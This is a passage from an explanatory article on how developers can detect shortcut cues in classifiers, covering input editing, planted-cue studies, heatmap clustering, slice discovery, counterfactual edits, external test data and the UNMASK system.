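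Counting flips also missed many of the changes in the same version. With the report present, only 4.7% of answers flipped, but the model's relative preference for "yes" or "no" moved substantially in 32.2% of trials. Most of these answers had started too far from the threshold to flip, like the X-rays with low lesion scores in Model C's test.

### How an edit can mislead

An edited image may look unlike anything the classifier has processed before. A black rectangle on an X-ray hides the lung, but it also adds a large, sharp-edged object that no real X-ray contains, and the label may change because of the rectangle. A control mask helps to measure this effect, as does repeating the test with different fillings. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and noise backgrounds, and *PSF-Med* (2026) replaces medical images with both a white image and noise.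 A result that stays the same across fillings is less likely to be caused by one odd filling.

An edit can also change two things at once. Blacking out an object removes its appearance but leaves its size and position visible in the shape of the black box. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects without backgrounds and tested it on backgrounds without objects. It was right about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because the size of the missing region was a clue. Saving the edited file can add a second change. If the developer saves only the edited X-rays as compressed JPEGs, the classifier may respond to the compression, as ProtoPNet did. The developer should process the originals with the same software and save them in the same format.

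The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. A tester who removes the image and adds this instruction has made two changes, and could underestimate how many questions the model can answer from the text.

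Cues that can substitute for each other are harder to test. Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray diseased if it has a tag or if the exposure is dark, and the hospital that uses tags also takes dark X-rays. Removing the tags from that hospital's X-rays won't change the labels, because the exposure is still dark. Correcting only the exposure won't change them either, because the tags are still there. The labels will change only if both are corrected. Adding the tag to light, untagged X-rays would also reveal its effect, which is a good reason to test both adding and removing a cue.

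If the classifier required both cues, adding a tag to a light X-ray would have no effect, and the developer could again wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the tag. Testing every combination solves this for a few cues but quickly becomes impractical as the number grows, since two cues need four versions of each image and five need 32.

Many heatmap methods only calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel of the original image. Nobody has added or removed a tag, so a bright spot on the tag doesn't show that the tag caused the label. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps could suggest reliance on a shortcut even in models that didn't rely on it. They knew this because they had added the shortcut to images and measured the spurious score. A heatmap is a reasonable way to choose which part of the image to edit first.

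### Combining similar examples with an editor

Most people who look at example images can't run any of these tests because they only have the pictures. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface that gives people both examples and a way to edit the model's input. Its main version was for a network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into normal beats and three kinds of irregular ones.

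The user sees the heartbeat and a row of 50 dots, one for each of its nearest neighbours in the training data, coloured by class. Selecting some of the dots overlays those heartbeats, which makes it easy to see whether they look alike. The user can then amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the original heartbeat. The interface finds the nearest neighbours of the edited version and draws lines to the ones that are also neighbours of the original.

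The researchers also made a prototype for simple drawings. When they erased the inner rings from a drawing of an onion, almost all its neighbours became blueberries, which suggested that the network associated the rings with onions.

In the main study, 11 physicians and three medical students judged 12 heartbeats with each of three displays. Four of the 12 predictions were wrong each time. These are the average shares of predictions they accepted:

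| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the heartbeat (LIME) | 64% | 73% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Nearest neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

Unlike in the dog experiment, the neighbours helped people reject errors. The participants in this study knew the subject, and their display included neighbours from other classes. Adding the editor made no clear difference to how many errors they accepted, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference, and everyone used the editor last.

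Ten participants used the editor to test a specific idea. One thought the network had labeled a beat "ventricular ectopic" because it was narrow, and predicted that the network would classify it as normal if it were stretched. It did, and the participant became more confident in the original label. However, another participant had said that the main spike in such beats should be broad. The edit had confirmed a guess about what the network was using, but the participant took this as support for the diagnosis. The test also involved only one edit of one heartbeat, with no control.

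Some participants didn't use the editor because they couldn't think of anything to test. This was particularly common among the medical students, who often said they didn't know enough but that someone with more experience might know what to try.

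## How to look for cues nobody has suspected

Some participants left the heartbeat editor unused because they couldn't think of anything to test, and a developer with an X-ray classifier can easily have the same problem. Changing an image tests only a cue that somebody has already thought of. Adebayo and colleagues examined how hard it is to find a cue without knowing what to look for. They planted cues in training images, confirmed that networks had learned to use them, and checked whether common explanation methods revealed them.

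### Planted cues and a blinded study

The networks sorted hand X-rays into five stages of growth, graded knee X-rays for arthritis or identified ten breeds of dog. The researchers trained some of them on images in which one class always had a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background). On the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. This produced defective models, with high spurious scores, and sound ones, with low spurious scores.

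They tested three types of explanation:

- **Heatmaps**, which they made with four different methods.
- **Concept scores**, from a method called TCAV. A person supplies images that show a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. TCAV trains a small linear classifier to separate these from other images by the network's internal representation, which gives a direction for the concept. The score measures how sensitive a class is to movement in that direction.
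- **Influential training images**, ranked by their estimated effect on the loss for the test image.

In the blinded study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly assigned group that the model might rely on accidental cues and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings:

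| | Sound model, not told | Defective model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Of these displays, influential training images are the most similar to a set of example images. The median rating when people saw them was 3 in every condition. Among people who hadn't been told about accidental cues, these images raised more doubt than predictions alone did, but they raised as much doubt about the sound model as about the defective one.

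Only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. A concept score puts a number on a named cue, which probably greatly helps someone who already suspects accidental cues. But people have to choose the concepts, so a tag that nobody thought to include has no score.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to reject the defective model conclusively. They are right, since heatmaps and concept scores lowered its median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But these methods did not lower the sound model's median rating, so they seem to have given uninformed participants some help.

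### Whether the heatmaps really looked alike

The researchers also compared heatmaps by computer. To imitate someone who doesn't know about the cue, they took images without it and compared the sound model's heatmaps with the defective model's. They used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. If the heatmaps looked the same, nobody could identify the defective model from them. These are the scores for the hospital tag:

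| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

These scores don't fit the paper's conclusion well. Adebayo and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity and one between 0.5 and 0.7 means moderate similarity. Seven of the nine scores in the first three rows are in the weak band, and the other two are just above it. So for three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps looked rather different.

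The conclusion may still be right. A developer normally has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, so a difference between two heatmaps is of little use unless one looks wrong by itself. Two sound models trained from different random starting values would also produce somewhat different heatmaps. The scores need that comparison as a baseline, but the paper's measures don't include it. The blinded study is better evidence because it tested what people concluded from the explanations.

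When an image did have a tag, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. For dogs, the similarity of plain gradient heatmaps to this ideal was 0.71 for the defective model and 0.76 for the sound model, even though the sound model ignored the tag. A developer who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap would therefore have learned very little about whether the model was defective.

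Blur was even harder to detect than the tag. Even when a defective model was given blurred images, the similarity of its heatmaps to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. Concept scores also failed to detect reliance on blur, even when the researchers tested for blur specifically.

Adebayo and colleagues measured what share of the training images ranked most influential belonged to the same class as the test image. This share rose when the model was defective. A tagged test image brought up tagged training images, which all came from one class, so the shortcut made the display look more consistent. The researchers warn that this could give people false confidence.

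### A reply with a different measure

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. They tested the measure for unsuspected cues on two artificial heatmap methods, one that marked exactly what an ideal method should mark and one that produced random noise. The scores were 0.991 and 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished the two.

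That criticism may not fully apply to the original scores. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two pictures of random noise, so the two groups must have calculated or scaled something differently.

Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human viewer with a trained detector:

1. Train 100 defective models and 100 sound ones on the same task, with different starting values.
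2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a detector to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new images.

The detector's accuracy is the score. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and would suggest that the explanations contain no usable information about the defect. The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes and planted a square, a stripe or noise:

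| | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concept scores | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

All three types of explanation therefore contained information about the planted cue. With heatmaps of the three-dimensional shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the cue and came from other classes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person could see no obvious sign in these heatmaps.

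The reply's results don't contradict the blinded study, because the reply tested what a program could extract from explanations, while the study tested what people noticed. The detector also learned from 70 defective models that all used the same cue, an advantage a developer would lack, since anyone who had those models would already know about the cue. The reply gives researchers a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it doesn't provide a way to find an unknown shortcut in a single model.

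### Reading a random sample of errors

The cheapest search is to read errors, and people often do it too casually. A more careful version has five steps:

1. Draw errors at random from images the model did not train on.
2. Write down everything unusual about each one, including the borders, exposure and background.
3. Count how often each property occurs.
4. Count the same properties in a random sample of correct predictions with the same true label.
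5. Treat any property that is much more common among the errors as a suspect, and test it by editing images.

The fourth step prevents the common mistake of blaming errors on a feature that is just as common in correctly labelled images. If 20 of 30 wrongly labelled X-rays show a pacemaker, but so do 20 of 30 correctly labelled ones, those numbers give no reason to blame the pacemaker.

The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose a shortcut causes one error in ten. A sample of 30 errors will contain three of these on average, but it has an 18% chance of containing at most one, which is too few to reveal a pattern. With 100 errors, that chance is about 0.03%.

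Some models don't make enough errors to read. Delzer and Bender's tissue network, for example, left only two among its validation images.

### Grouping images to find where errors concentrate

Slice discovery tries to do the sorting automatically. A slice is a subset of images that share some property, and the aim is to find slices where the model does unusually badly:

1. Take labelled images that the model did not train on, and record the internal representation of each.
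2. Within each true class, group the images by similarity of representation.
3. Calculate the error rate in each group.
4. Look at the groups with the highest error rates and try to name what the images in them share.
5. Collect new images with that property and measure the error rate again.

Suppose Model B's representation records only the hospital tag. Grouping all 1,000 X-rays by that representation would put the 500 with a tag in one group and the 500 without in another. Each group would contain 50 errors, a rate of 10%, so nothing would look wrong. If the developer groups the diseased patients' X-rays separately, the model is right on all 450 with a tag and wrong on all 50 without one.

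New images are necessary because some groups will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images of every kind, and a developer divides 1,000 images into 50 groups of 20. There is an 89% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 25% or more. Anyone who studies the 20 images in such a group long enough will probably find something they have in common.

The weakness of this approach is that the groups are hard to name. In its review of earlier work, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method by Sohoni and co-workers that groups representations in this way, and notes that it produces only group numbers, which people can't interpret directly. The paper also mentions a method that turns systematic errors into written descriptions, but a computer can't run those descriptions on new data to check them.

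A real medical collection shows how much a good name can reveal. Delzer and Bender used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs develop, and trained a network to tell early follicles from growing ones. The proper evidence is the number of cell layers around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size isn't a valid criterion. Nobody planted this shortcut:

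| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Early follicles | 776 | 155 |
| Growing follicles | 117 | 459 |

A rule that used only size would be right on 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. The network was right on 84.5% of its test images overall, but when the researchers grouped the images by stage and size, its accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 48.1%.

### Clustering heatmaps

Reading errors finds a shortcut only where it fails. Heatmap clustering can also find one that is producing correct labels. Lapuschkin and co-workers introduced a method for this in 2019, called Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, and used it to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Delzer and Bender describe how it works:

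1. Compute a heatmap $h_i$ for every image, and usually shrink it.
2. Measure the similarity between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

3. Put these similarities in a matrix $S$, with 0 for heatmaps that aren't neighbours. Calculate $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total similarity to its neighbours.
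4. Take the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each heatmap $k$ numbers, and heatmaps with many strong links between them get similar numbers.
5. Cluster the heatmaps by these numbers, or draw them as points on a flat map.
6. Look at the images in each cluster and decide whether the model is using something it should.

The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If a classifier used the hospital tag for some X-rays and lesions for others, the heatmaps with a bright corner should form their own cluster. A developer could then inspect a few clusters instead of a thousand heatmaps. The method can also use relevance scores from deep inside the network, which helps with properties such as colour and texture that occupy the same pixels and would overlap in an ordinary heatmap.

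Delzer and Bender tried this method on nine collections with known shortcuts and got usable results on five. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. With the smiling faces, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. It gave no usable result when the shortcut for blond hair was the person's gender, which shows up in many small features instead of one place.

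Even these results needed a lot of manual work. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew maps with many different settings and marked the clusters by hand. The choice of layer mattered most. The researchers could recognise a good map because they already knew what the shortcut was. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

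The method twice found something the researchers weren't looking for. In the tissue images, it separated a few pictures with a black bar across them, which all happened to show healthy tissue. In the photographs of hair, it grouped people by the colour of the background. Delzer and Bender treat these results as failures, because the clusters hid the shortcuts they were trying to recover. For a developer who didn't already suspect a particular cue, the clusters would have been useful leads, although the developer would still have had to add or remove the black bar to find out whether the network used it.

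Programs that automatically look for candidate concepts have similar trouble. Adebayo and colleagues examined one that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, so it can't find a tag that never becomes a separate segment. The cutting step isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested and didn't work for stripes or blur.

### Asking for many small edits

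Counterfactual explainers can also suggest cues, because the program selects what to change. Ordinary explainers may keep returning the same edit. Delzer and Bender used Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which makes several edited versions of an image and blocks changes it has already used, so each version must switch the label in a different way.

A person then labels each edited image. Suppose a network changes its label from "not smiling" to "smiling" after an edit that only makes the watermark bolder. The person will say that the face still isn't smiling, which exposes the shortcut even if nobody had thought about watermarks. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits on which the person agrees with the network's new label.

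Four edits of each of 200 healthy X-rays would give a radiologist 800 pictures to judge. If the radiologist agreed that 200 of them now showed disease, feedback accuracy would be 25%. The other 600 would show what else can make the classifier output "diseased".

Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer of each network on such rejected edits, keeping their original labels. A second network, trained on balanced data, replaced the human judge. Average accuracy across the four groups rose from 51.1% to 94.5% in the task with the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% for smiling faces. The method received no labels for the shortcuts, so the edits had evidently exposed them.

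The method didn't work everywhere. On one version of the tissue images, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. A developer who relied on it alone for those images could have missed the colour cast.

### Testing on images from another source

External data are test images from a source that supplied none of the training data. They can reveal a shortcut even if nobody suspected it, because cues that predict the label in one place often fail in another. The COVID-19 networks described earlier performed worse on images of this kind.

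The test can expose a hidden cue only if that cue follows a different pattern in the second place. Suppose a new hospital sends 1,000 X-rays, half of them from sick patients, and never uses tags. Model B will classify every patient as healthy and score 50%, while Model A will still score 90%. If the new hospital tags its patients in the same pattern as the old one, both models will score 90% and the test won't show that Model B relies on the tags.

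A drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. The new patients may have milder disease, or the new hospital's doctors may use a different definition of pneumonia. Before blaming a shortcut, a developer should:

1. Check that both sources define and record the diagnosis in the same way.
2. Compare accuracy among patients of similar age and severity.
3. List visible differences between the sources, such as markings, exposure, cropping and file format.
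4. Train a separate network to tell the sources apart, and look at what it uses.
5. Edit the most likely differences, one at a time, and see whether the classifier's labels change.

The fourth step can suggest differences that people overlooked, such as the metal tokens that helped Zech and colleagues' network identify the hospital. But a network that can tell two hospitals apart shows only that the images contain a cue a network can use. The disease classifier may not use it, so the last step is necessary.

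### Proposing cues automatically and then verifying them

Ravuru and Srivastava have automated the whole sequence for text. UNMASK, their system, looks for shortcuts in a text classifier in four stages:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
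2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. The program screens the classifier on counter-evidence cases, in which the pattern is present but the right label is not the one that usually goes with it.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code checks that the pattern has gone, a second language model checks the meaning, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the suspected label falls.

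Testing patterns twice prevents many false discoveries. If a developer tests 100 useless patterns against three labels each and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 15 of the 300 combinations will pass. On average, fewer than one of those will pass the same test on separate data. UNMASK also applies a statistical correction for the number of combinations it tries.

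The counter-evidence cases in the third stage are conflict cases. For the hospital tag, the screen would compare how often a model gives the label "diseased" to healthy people with and without a tag:

| | Healthy, tag | Healthy, no tag |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Model B | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 450 (0%) |

Model A would pass the screen and Model B would fail. A real model that failed might be responding to something that accompanies the tag rather than to the tag itself, and the edits in the fourth stage are meant to test for this.

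In the main experiment, a classifier had to label pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high for pairs that contained the word "never", but that doesn't show whether a classifier uses the word. UNMASK confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, while a related model, RoBERTa, relied on six. RoBERTa was trained on the same sentence pairs but did not use patterns for contradiction that BERT used.

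The system also found shortcuts that researchers already knew about, such as predicting that one sentence follows from another if they share many words. For classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, it confirmed no shortcuts, and retraining to remove the unconfirmed patterns didn't help. This is reassuring, because a system that always found shortcuts wouldn't be much use.

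Developers of image classifiers could follow the same order: propose many cues, check which ones correlate with the label, screen them on conflict cases and then edit images. Each step is harder with images. A line of code can determine with certainty whether a text contains "never", but finding a hospital tag requires another image model, which will make mistakes. Removing a tag can also leave traces in the image, whereas removing a word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. And a language model shown X-rays will probably suggest tags and wires before compression artifacts.

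According to Ravuru and Srivastava, image methods from 2025 cover parts of this sequence. One, by Zheng and co-workers, finds directions inside a network that correspond to shortcuts, but doesn't put them in a readable form. Another, SpurLens, compares accuracy on images that naturally contain a cue with accuracy on images that don't. This can show that accuracy is higher or lower when the cue is present, but without editing the images it can't show that the cue causes the difference.

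### How much an empty search is worth

A developer may try several of these methods and find no shortcuts. How strongly this suggests that the classifier has none depends on how often the search finds a shortcut when there is one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 20% of shortcuts, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%. If it detects 90% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. A report that "we searched and found nothing" is therefore much stronger evidence when the search can detect most shortcuts.

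Planting cues is a way to measure this detection rate:

1. Choose several kinds of cue that could plausibly occur, such as a small mark, a change in exposure and a difference in background.
2. Plant each one in a copy of the training data and train a model on it.
3. Add the cue to test images to confirm that the model uses it. If the model ignores the cue, the search can't be blamed for missing it.
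4. Train some models without a planted cue, to measure false alarms.
5. Have people who don't know which models are which carry out the search.
6. Report how many cues they found of each kind, and how many false alarms they raised.

The number of planted cues limits what the developer can claim. If searchers find all five of five planted cues, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound on an error rate. If they find all ten of ten, it could still be as low as 74%.

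Results for one kind of cue may not apply to another. Heatmaps matched a planted tag far better than a planted blur, and heatmap clustering found background brightness but not gender. A search that finds every planted tag may therefore still miss a cue such as image exposure, and the report should list results for the two separately.

Planted cues also tend to be strong. Adebayo and colleagues gave the cue to every image in one class, and adding it made their defective models switch to that class more than 85% of the time. Model C, which changed only 23% of its labels when a tag appeared, would probably be harder to catch. The developer can test this by planting weaker cues, for example by putting the tag on 60% of the diseased patients and 40% of the healthy ones, and seeing at what strength the search begins to miss them.
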